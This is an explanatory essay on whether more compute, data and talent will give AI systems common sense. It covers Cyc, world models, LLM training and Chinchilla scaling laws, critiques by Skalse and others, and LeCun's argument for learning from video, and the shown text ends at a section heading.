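# Will more compute and investment give AI common sense, and could a different design get there first?

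## What common sense, world models and the mainstream approach are

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people, causes and purposes that lets a person act sensibly in situations nobody has described to them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give it to machines since the late 1950s. They still disagree about how much of it current systems have and whether making those systems larger will supply the rest.

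Suppose a boy knocks a glass of milk off a table while a five-year-old watches. She expects the glass to fall because nothing holds it up any more, and to still exist if it rolls under a cupboard. She expects it to break on tiles but perhaps survive on carpet. She knows the milk will end up on the floor and won't go back in, and she keeps her bare feet away from the pieces. She also has a fair idea whether the boy slipped or meant to annoy his sister, what his mother will think when she hears the noise, and why somebody then goes for a broom. Nobody taught her this as a list, and she can apply it to a vase she has never seen before.

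*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese article on world models, contrasts such a child with a chatbot. Asked about the falling glass, the chatbot talks about potential energy, elastic deformation and stress waves, while the child says that the glass broke. The chatbot's answer is not wrong, though, and the contrast is weak evidence about which would cope better in a real kitchen.

### Facts, expertise and general intelligence

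Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to make "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" for practical ends. This takes more than knowing obvious facts, such as whether a wheelbarrow outweighs a grizzly bear, because a person must also apply the right piece of knowledge without being asked for it. On their account, people get through most of the day on routine, turn first to common sense when something odd interrupts it, and use slower analysis only if common sense fails. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a robot waiter that has gone to fetch a guest some wine and finds a dead cockroach in the glass. The robot should stop pouring, and it needs no obscure fact to work that out.

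Expert skill is also different from common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) described an expert system as a program meant to embody what an expert in a certain domain knows and can do. Such programs tend to fail just outside their domain, which engineers call brittleness. A standard example is a medical program that diagnoses measles when given a description of reddish spots on a rusty car.

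Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to learn and do nearly any mental task a person can. It includes common sense but is much broader. A five-year-old, for example, has plenty of common sense but could not keep a company's books. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (Latapie, 2025) says that all animals have common sense and need it to survive. Its definition also requires a system to start from minimal prior knowledge. This requirement nearly decides the dispute in advance, because it counts against any network trained on a large part of the internet, however sensibly the network behaves. A definition based on what a system can do would not restrict how the system acquired that ability.

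### The attempt to write common sense down

The first well-known proposal for giving a program common sense is nearly as old as the field of AI. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, outlined a program called the advice taker, which he had presented at a symposium in 1958. It would receive statements of fact in a logical language and deduce what to do, whereas an ordinary program is given the steps. McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. Told that he is at his desk, that his car is at home, and that he can walk to the car and drive from home to the airport, the program should conclude that he ought to walk to the car and drive. McCarthy and Minsky, in an MIT progress report, described the advice taker as a system for instructing a computer in declarative sentences as well as imperative ones.

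In 1984 Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to supply the facts. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) blamed the limits of large software on its brittleness and the amount of labour needed to build it. They planned to encode encyclopedia articles by hand in a formal language, 400 at first and then about 30,000. By 1990 the team had changed its target to the knowledge that encyclopedia writers leave out because they assume readers already have it. One of Lenat's test passages said that Napoleon died in 1821 and that Wellington was greatly saddened. To understand it, a program needs rules about death, time and war, and some grasp of why a general might mourn an enemy. Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading once it held enough rules, so the project itself relied on quantity.

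Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, estimated that the project had so far taken a person-century and produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms. A short history titled *CYC* recounts a 1994 visit by the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who was impressed by the experiment but found that the system worked only within a narrow range. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a commercial use in which Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It found from an old organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and applied the common-sense rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. But the company's staff still interviewed experts and entered the results for each new client. Liu, in *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary for the project, reports that it took 40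 years, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence that it led to general intelligence.

Cyc stayed brittle partly because there were always more gaps in its rules to fill. It once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue, because it had a rule that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue must keep its shape. Scenes that look simple also take a lot of reasoning to understand. In Davis and Marcus's example, the severed horse's head in *The Godfather*, a viewer must grasp that Hagen foresaw that Woltz would realize that Hagen had put the head there to show him how easily Hagen could have him killed.

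Brachman and Levesque see a different problem with systems like Cyc, which they regard as calculators for facts. In their view, the user supplies the goals and the sense of what matters by choosing the question and judging what the answer is good for. They expect the stored knowledge to be useful one day as one component of a larger system. If they are right, a very large stock of everyday facts does not show that a system has common sense, whether people typed the facts in or a neural network absorbed them from text.

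### World models

A world model is an internal representation of how a situation works that a person or machine can use to predict the results of an event or action. The idea is usually credited to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. The organism can use this model to try out alternatives, pick the best and react to future situations before they arise. Craik described three steps. The senses translate outside events into patterns of nerve activity, those patterns produce further patterns through reasoning, and the organism turns the results into actions or into predictions that come true. In the glass example, the child sees the glass near the edge, predicts that it will break, and moves it back.

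For Craik, a model must have a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. It need not look like the original. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combined oscillations of various frequencies, looked nothing like the sea, but its output closely followed the water level. Craik added that every model breaks down somewhere, and he offered the whole account as a hypothesis for which the evidence from anatomy was "scanty". His definition doesn't rule out that the numbers in a language model, which are fitted to text, might model a kitchen, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

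Companies now use the term "world model" loosely. In the article by 蒋, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that it has become a label for everything current AI lacks. World Labs applies it to Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes from a text prompt, and Google DeepMind applies it to Genie 3, which generates interactive environments that a user can explore for a few minutes. 蒋 uses the term only for a mechanism inside an agent that lets it predict the results of its decisions before it acts. This is closer to Craik's idea of an organism that carries the model in its own head.

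A world model is stable if it gives consistent answers under three kinds of change:

- **Rewording.** "The glass slid off the counter" and "the counter no longer had the glass on it, because it slid" should lead to the same prediction.
- **Time.** The answer should be the same tomorrow as today, and the glass should stay broken through a long story in which forty other things happen.
- **Circumstances.** With a carpet under the table, or in an orbiting spacecraft, the prediction should change, and in the way that the new facts require.

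Davis and Marcus documented failures of the first two kinds in Google Translate in June 2015. The program correctly chose the German for "labouring" when an electrician was working and for "functioning" when a telephone was. When they put a few words between subject and verb, it swapped the two verbs. The same query could also give different results minutes apart. For the third condition, 蒋 cites a 2024 study of a model trained on directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes until the researchers required a detour.

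Stability is a matter of degree, and the wording of a question sways human judgement too. Stable answers can also be wrong. A child who believed that all glasses bounce might give the same wrong answer every time.

### How companies make a large language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to be useful. The network is made up of a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a design from 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets the network use every earlier part of a text when it processes the latest part.

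In the first stage, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "the glass fell off the table and", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares these with the token that actually came next and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

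If "broke" came next and the network gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it would be about 0.69. The program then works backwards through the layers, finds which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Parameters that somehow capture the rule that glass breaks give better predictions, even though nobody writes that rule in. The loss also falls in a regular way as compute, data and parameters increase, a pattern known as scaling laws.

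A network fresh from this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. So developers show it examples of good answers and then ask people to choose between pairs of its outputs. A second network learns to give each output a score r that fits those choices, commonly through the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one output scores one point higher than another, raters should thus prefer it about 73% of the time. The developers then train the LLM to produce high-scoring outputs using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes actions that lead to reward more likely. This rewards whatever the raters liked, which sometimes includes confident mistakes.

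Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the patterns behind the successful ones. This method is harder to apply to everyday situations, because few of them have answers that a computer can check. 蒋 calls next-word prediction the sole aim of an LLM, which is accurate for the first stage of training but omits reinforcement learning.

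The last ingredient is the long intermediate text that a model generates before it answers a user. In this text it can lay out steps, test alternatives and correct errors, and generating more of it often improves results on hard problems. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during use, so whatever it works out in one conversation is lost by the next unless an outside store keeps it. These systems therefore lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills while in use.

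The mainstream approach is to train large transformers to predict text and other media, then train them further with reinforcement learning. These models improve mostly through scaling, which means using more compute, data or parameters with much the same method.

### Four degrees of departure

Critics of the mainstream approach want to replace very different amounts of it.

The mildest change is to swap one kind of network layer for another. Mamba, published by Albert Gu and Tri Dao in 2023, replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size, which the network updates at each token. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas with attention it grows roughly with the square of the length. Next-token prediction and the method of adjusting parameters stay the same.

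A second group of researchers changes the training objective. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learns from video with parts of the picture hidden. It predicts an abstract summary of what the hidden part contains, such as a rolling ball, rather than the missing pixels. This makes it a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The network is still a transformer.

Others would keep the language model and combine it with explicit symbols and rules in a neurosymbolic system. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, propose doing this with Cyc. An inference engine would deduce consequences from curated knowledge, and a person could inspect every step and trace the source of each premise. The paper does not report a working version of the combined system.

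The most radical alternative replaces the learning algorithm. Monty, the software of the Thousand Brains Project founded by Jeff Hawkins, learns an object's shape by moving a sensor over it and recording which features it detects at which locations. Its design is modelled on a theory of the brain's cortex. It learns through quick local updates instead of passing errors backwards through a deep network.

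A design that departs further from the mainstream can reuse less of the software, chips and know-how built around transformers, so it has to offer a larger advantage to be worth the effort.

### The claims in dispute

The most optimistic claim about the mainstream approach is that continued growth in compute, talent and money will give AI common sense. Latapie denies this and argues that scaling alone brings diminishing returns. Marcus and Davis argue in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that the problem is still unsolved.

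A separate claim is that neural networks can form stable world models at all. This could be true even if the optimistic forecast is wrong, perhaps because the networks need a kind of experience that text does not supply, or because the money runs out first. If it is false, more compute will produce better imitations of common sense, but the networks' answers will still change when someone rephrases the question or adds a detail, such as a carpet under the table.

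The remaining claim is that a non-mainstream design may reach general intelligence before the mainstream approach. In its strongest version, there is an architectural shortcut, a design that would need much less compute or time to get there. Such a design could still be a neural network, and even a transformer with a different training objective would qualify if it reduced the compute or time enough.

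## The case that more compute, talent and money will produce common sense

The optimistic forecast rests on four premises, although its supporters seldom state all of them:

1. Companies will keep putting more compute, talent and money into AI.
2. As they do, models will make smaller errors in predicting text, by amounts that researchers can estimate in advance.
3. Below a certain error, a model can improve further only by modelling the world that the text describes.
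4. A system that models the everyday world well enough to do this has common sense.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. Spending might stop growing while the errors are still too large, or the errors might keep shrinking only because models memorise more facts. A model might also correctly predict that a glass will break but still leave it at the edge of the table when controlling a robot.

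### What each input contributes

The best-known argument for compute is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the continuing exponential fall in the cost of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed write human knowledge into their programs, because this helps within the span of a typical project. A few years later much more compute is available, and methods that can use it perform better. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), lists his examples as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

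Sutton's second lesson, quoted in the reading notes *The bitter lesson of AI research*, is that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, because the real world is endlessly complex, and should build in only the methods that can discover such things. Lenat did the opposite with Cyc. But Sutton's examples come from fields where success is easy to measure. His lesson also favours learning and search in general, so it gives no special reason to think that predicting text is the right thing to scale.

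Sutton gives talent a smaller role than most forecasts do. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Todd (2025) treats the growing research workforce as a driver of progress alongside compute, because researchers find algorithms that reach the same result with less computation. He estimated that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year and that training compute grows more than fourfold. He multiplied the two to get a twelvefold yearly rise in "effective compute". By his figures, effective compute rose 300,000-fold between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), and he expected a similar increase by about 2028.

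Researchers also invent new ways to use compute. In 2024, when progress from training on text alone seemed to slow, developers began to get large gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Todd adds two more sources of progress: letting models generate more reasoning before they answer, and connecting them to memory and tools so they can carry out long tasks. Money pays for chips, electricity and researchers, and revenue from one generation of models helps finance the next.

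Todd expected this growth to meet bottlenecks around 2030, so general intelligence would either arrive by about then or take much longer. Expert opinion has swung in both directions since he wrote. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls making a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but opinion was shifting back by the time he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later.

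These changes of mind are mostly about programming, and Todd's forecast is about general intelligence, not common sense in particular. He concedes that AI might stay poor at ill-defined tasks that depend on a lot of context. People rely most on common sense in those tasks, so his forecast could come true for science and software and still be wrong for the robot waiter with a cockroach in the wine glass.

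### How prediction error falls with scale

Of the four premises, the second has the firmest evidence. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and the team trained them on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It then fitted a formula to the results:

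L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because a writer's next word can't always be predicted. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text.

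The team tested its conclusions by building a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens therefore take about 100 times the compute, and the formula then gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

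In terms of probability, the model's typical estimate for the actual next token (strictly, the geometric mean) rises from about 14% to about 16%. An ideal predictor would reach only about 18%. Another hundredfold increase in compute would bring the loss to about 1.75, so each hundredfold increase closes about half of the remaining gap to the ideal predictor. The formula includes the diminishing returns that Latapie complains about. Supporters of scaling accept them but argue that the later, smaller reductions in loss are worth more than the earlier ones.

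The original constants are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original formula fitted them badly. A lead author on the Chinchilla paper confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The new estimates, E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give a loss of 1.97 for a model of Chinchilla's size and 1.89 for one with ten times the parameters and training data. The original formula gave 1.81 for the larger model, which is just below the new value of E, the limit on how far more compute can reduce the loss. The uncertainty in E is large enough to cover that difference, but a forecast can still depend heavily on details of the fit.

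Predictions also become less reliable the further researchers extend the curve. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but predicts a model's loss less accurately as the gap in compute grows between that model and the ones used to fit the formula. However, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between an invented believer and sceptic, uses this as evidence for the believer. The pattern is real, but engineers have to measure it again for each family of models.

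Chinchilla also shows how talented researchers can improve a model without more compute. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had advised that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this mistake to measurements taken early in training, before the models had finished improving. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and text at the same rate. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but it had a quarter of the parameters, trained on over four times the text, and beat Gopher on nearly every task.

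This recipe, about 20 tokens for each parameter, minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio stays nearly constant at larger scales because the exponents a and b are almost equal. But developers often train a smaller model on more text than the recipe calls for, because a smaller model costs less to run, which matters once millions of people use it.

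None of these numbers measures common sense. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied collection, yet both models scored 81.8% on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical knowledge. Chinchilla scored almost five percentage points higher on Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. One pair of models cannot establish how loss relates to common sense, but these results show that loss can improve without raising the score on a common-sense test.

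### Why better prediction might require common sense

Gwern Branwen gave the fullest argument for the third premise in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. Branwen's starting point is that people constantly produce text that depends on logic, causes and the permanence of objects, even when they mention none of these. A model trained to predict this text must learn the easy regularities first, and it benefits from learning the hard ones only after that.

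Branwen measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the penalty for giving the right character a probability of one half. The figures below are rough estimates of how far each kind of learning lowers the loss.

| What the model has learned | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every character is equally likely | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and basic punctuation | 3 to 4 |
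| Which words tend to appear near each other | just under 3 |
| Some word order, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington" | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a human reader | about 0.7 |

Most of the fall in a language model's loss comes from learning spelling and vocabulary, and common sense hardly affects the average. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit to the model's loss. Spread over the 73 characters of the sentence, this is less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. An error about whether ice cream in a freezer melts or freezes, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, adds even less to the average because such cases are rare. Branwen concludes that the last bits are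 the "deepest", since a model that has learned everything easy can reduce its loss further only by getting such cases right.

Branwen uses arithmetic to argue that a model given enough data will learn general methods rather than memorise. A network can store tens of thousands of sums more easily than it can learn a general method of addition, so it memorises early in training. But a large part of the internet contains far more sums than any network can store. At some point the general method becomes the easier way to predict them all, and training then favours it. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar claim in an interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

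Everyday physics is less regular than addition, where a short rule covers every sum. Whether a dropped glass breaks depends on how far it falls, how thick it is and what it lands on, and writers rarely record all three. A model that memorised associations between "glass", "fell" and "broke" would be right most of the time. Only the few passages where those associations fail, such as a story in which the glass lands on thick carpet, would push the model to learn something better.

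Branwen raised several doubts of this kind. The signal from reasoning might be so faint that a model would need more text than exists, or a network might keep absorbing facts without learning anything more general. The transformer might also be the wrong design. Branwen thought GPT-3 had made these problems less likely, because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. That is evidence that prediction can produce general skills, but it does not show that common sense will be among them.

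### Abilities that critics said would not come

The strongest support for the forecast comes from a run of failed predictions. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Everyone knows this, he said, but no text explains it. Todd points out that GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly within a year.

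In the 2010s many researchers thought a machine would need real understanding to solve the Winograd schemas, a set of puzzles about pronouns, and GPT-4 solved those as well. In 2020 Branwen expected that models with at most 10 trillion parameters would solve Winogrande, a larger set in the same style. In Patel's 2023 debate the sceptic cites SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, on which GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8%. About a year later OpenAI's o3 reportedly solved more than 70% of a vetted subset, which is not the same test but is close enough to show a large change.

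Patel fairly concludes from this record that critics can always attribute a success to a huge store of memorised phrases afterwards, but none of them predicted that such a store would do so well. People who trusted in scaling were less surprised.

The record also has weaknesses. Famous questions soon appear in articles and forum posts, so a later model's training text may have included LeCun's table example many times. LeCun's broader claim was about a kind of knowledge, and one correct answer shows only that text can convey that particular fact. Developers had also changed more than scale between the models, adding human feedback, better data and, later, reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The failed predictions are therefore good evidence against declaring a particular ability out of reach, and better evidence for compute and talent together than for compute alone. They are weaker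 evidence that every part of common sense will arrive in the same way.

### Skalse's objections and the replies to them

Joar Skalse (2023), in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, collected objections to this reasoning without presenting them as his settled view. He first notes that even GPT-1, a small model from 2018, was more accurate than people at guessing the next word. Matching people's accuracy at this task is therefore not enough to match them at answering questions. Supporters of scaling have to claim either that a model close to the lowest possible loss could answer questions as well as a person, or that such a model would contain the working parts of intelligence, which somebody could extract.

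Skalse then describes a clearly unintelligent program that stores its training text in a lookup table. If a passage is in the table, the program gives the continuation that most often followed it. If the passage is new, the program treats every word as equally likely to come next. With enough text and memory, its loss would fall arbitrarily close to the minimum set by the unpredictability of language. If a steadily falling loss were enough to prove that a method leads to general intelligence, it would also prove that the lookup table does.

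Supporters can answer that the lookup table would improve far too slowly to matter. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token passages. Most of these are nonsense, but trillions of tokens of training text still contain only a tiny share of the sensible ones. Language models do well on passages they have never seen. Hoffmann and colleagues, for instance, trained their models on less than one full pass through the data, so they measured loss almost entirely on new text, where a lookup table could not have done as well.

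This reply rules out the literal table but not a patchwork of shortcuts. Skalse gives the example of a child who has memorised that any number times zero is zero, any number times one is itself, and a single digit times eleven is that digit written twice. The child gets a decent mark in arithmetic without understanding it. A network with thousands of comparable shortcuts about glasses, floors and spills would have a low average loss but fail in unfamiliar circumstances. Researchers cannot tell such a network from one with a stable world model by looking at loss figures. They have to vary the questions or look inside the network. Looking inside a model trained on the game Othello, for example, they found a representation of the board.

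The table also shows that supporters must argue that scaling will work with a practical amount of data, since almost any method succeeds with unlimited data. To halve the data term in the Chinchilla formula, a developer needs about 12 times as many tokens with the original constants and about 7 times as many with the re-estimated ones. Skalse observed that developers were already close to using all the text there is. Patel's sceptic estimates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times as much data as is available. His believer expects models to generate their own training data by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming has since partly confirmed this, but everyday common sense offers few problems whose answers can be checked in the same way.

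Skalse also objects that steady progress toward a goal doesn't show that more of the same will reach it. His example is a ladder, which gets taller in proportion to the material used to build it but can't be extended to the moon. He compares this to arguing that a program will become intelligent if people encode enough facts as logical statements, because each fact brings it closer to knowing everything. Lenat's team tried nearly this with Cyc and did not succeed.

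The ladder comparison is less damaging than it looks, because engineers can explain exactly why a ladder will fail, and nobody can yet explain why language models would. Patel's believer asks why a hard limit should lie just above models' current reasoning ability, when their performance has improved steadily while compute grew by eight orders of magnitude. But that puts the burden of proof entirely on the critics, and AI methods have often stopped working without warning. Skalse mentions that decision trees, an older technique, can correctly classify 45% of the pictures in a standard set of small images but cannot reach 99%. A traditional search method with clever rules could beat every human at chess but not at Go.

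What happened next in Go supports both sides. Programs eventually won with much more computation, as Sutton's lesson would suggest, but only after researchers replaced the old method with one based on neural networks. Language models have changed method too, though less drastically, since part of their recent progress comes from reinforcement learning that the original scaling curves did not include. If talent means the freedom to change methods whenever one stalls, the forecast becomes more plausible, but it is no longer about scaling. It might also come true through one of the designs that critics of the mainstream approach prefer.

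Skalse's remaining objection is that skill with words may not carry over to action. Training on internet text rewards a model for writing whatever would be least surprising to find there. Running a company or doing original research is a different task, and people have often assumed that a machine able to do one thing must be able to do another. For example, searching through possible moves turned out to be enough for a program to beat the best chess players, though many had believed it would need abstract ideas such as control of the centre.

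Supporters have two answers. Branwen's is that text includes descriptions of people acting, planning and failing, so a model must represent what makes actions succeed in order to predict the text. The other is that developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to complete tasks with tools. This makes the fourth premise easier to defend than when Skalse wrote, at least in software, where a model can try an action many times and get immediate feedback.

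The gap still matters for common sense. Brachman and Levesque complain that Cyc's user does part of the thinking by choosing the question, and this applies to a next-token predictor too. Somebody who asks whether a glass near the edge of a table is safe has already noticed that it might not be, while a household robot would have to notice this while doing something else. Better prediction may help with this, but the third premise does not guarantee it, even if it is true.

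### Which version of the claim could turn out to be false

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims about scaling that people conflate. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on new data falls as a power law when training compute grows. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as that error falls. Branwen uses the same labels differently. Branwen's strong hypothesis is that simply enlarging one suitable architecture will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour, and the weak one is that researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

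The weak hypothesis, in the philosophers' sense, could prove false. A company can predict a larger model's loss before training it, then compare the prediction with the result. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say that the hypothesis would be refuted if the loss curve stopped falling. But the Chinchilla formula itself predicts that the curve will flatten as it nears E, so only a loss clearly above the predicted curve would count as a failure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also find this hypothesis uninteresting by itself. People care about loss because they think it tracks ability.

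They argue that no result could disprove the strong hypothesis in its present form, because it does not say which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model lacks common sense, a supporter can always reply that the next one may have it. In 2020, Branwen openly answered "I don't know" to the question of what larger models would learn.

Some sudden jumps in ability may also result from how researchers score the tests. The two philosophers cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that apparent leaps in arithmetic vanished when they gave credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 60% to 90%. Its rate of fully correct answers then jumps from about 8% to 59%. This makes abilities more predictable than the strong hypothesis implies, so the hypothesis is easier to turn into a proper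 forecast.

A harder problem is working out what a test of common sense measures when a machine takes it. Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test of a child because human abilities tend to go together. A five-year-old who knows that a glass will break on tiles can nearly always say why a carpet might save it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that researchers have no comparable theory for language models, which have a different history and face different demands. A correct answer about tiles may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would handle the carpet, so a test has to check both.

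Supporters could make the forecast about common sense falsifiable by naming a test, a score and an amount of compute before training begins. For example, they might predict that a model trained by the same method with 100 times more compute will answer 95% of a new set of paired questions consistently, where the questions in each pair differ only in wording or in one circumstance that matters. Few supporters would agree to keep the method fixed, since they expect researchers to keep improving it. A forecast that includes talent needs a deadline instead, because supporters could otherwise explain any failure by saying that nobody has invented the right method yet. Todd's date is about 2030. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce general intelligence by 2040, and a 30% chance that language models and anything like them would not produce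 it.

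## The case for neural networks that learn from video and from their own actions

Yann LeCun was wrong about the object on the table, but his case against large language models does not depend on that example. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use to process images. He later spent 12 years at Meta and decided to leave in November 2025. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he finds language models useful but does not expect them to lead to real intelligence.

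LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He thinks a network should learn by predicting abstract summaries of what it will see, because most visual detail is unpredictable. To plan its actions, he argues, a system also needs a model of their effects. He would keep neural networks and most of the methods for training them.

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind for more than a decade, gives priority to learning by trial and error. His approach overlaps with LeCun's, since an agent can practise inside a world model, but the two disagree about how much of the learning should come from reward.

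### How much a child sees

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) compared the data that reaches a language model with the data that reaches a small child. For the language model, he assumed 10 trillion training tokens of about two bytes each. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and he counted two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second.

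Language model: 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^7 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

By these figures, a child receives as much data as the model in about 300 waking hours, and more than 50 times as much by age four. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish the model's training text. LeCun concludes that most of what people and animals know is not verbal. For example, children see how a glass tilts when a sleeve brushes it, but people rarely describe this in writing.

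The figure for the child is uncertain. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of notes that checks his claims, cites another estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that is about ten times lower. That would cut the child's lead to five or six times. Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner gets, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text contains what a writer has already picked out as important.

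Children born blind receive none of this visual data, but they grow up with common sense. This counts against LeCun's emphasis on volume. It is weaker evidence against his claim about text, because a blind child still drops things, bumps into them and feels which ones break.

### Learning to drive in 20 hours

LeCun's best-known comparison, in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), is between teenagers and self-driving systems. A teenager who has never driven can learn in about 20 hours. The best self-driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials, but still drove less reliably than a person.

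The gap in experience has grown since. The robotaxi company Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager covers 600 miles in 20 hours, and Waymo's road mileage alone is over 300,000 times that.

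LeCun attributes the difference to what the teenager already knows. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* gives the example of a brick wall. A learner expects the car to smash if she steers into one, without having to try it. In the 20 hours, she only has to learn what is specific to cars.

The comparison is a little unfair to the machine. Waymo covered many of those miles while carrying passengers, so the total does not measure how much practice the system needed. And a person with 20 hours of practice is still a beginner and not yet a safe driver. The Transformer article's author had to log 50 supervised hours in Florida before she could get a licence.

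A more serious reply is that people do not start from nothing. Newborns minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested in an interview with Transformer that people may be no better at learning in general, only better at learning what matters in the human world. On this view, evolution did most of the training and the 20 hours are the last step, so the fair comparison would be with the practice a machine needs after a long pretraining. In a debate with LeCun covered by The Decoder, the Google physicist Adam Brown likened next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule also produced complicated results.

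The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, so evolution cannot have stored much detail about glasses or brakes. It could have supplied reflexes, preferences and a good way of learning. If so, the argument from evolution is a reason to look for that way of learning. That search is closer to LeCun's programme than to scaling, but the argument is not evidence that LeCun has found it.

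### The argument that errors multiply

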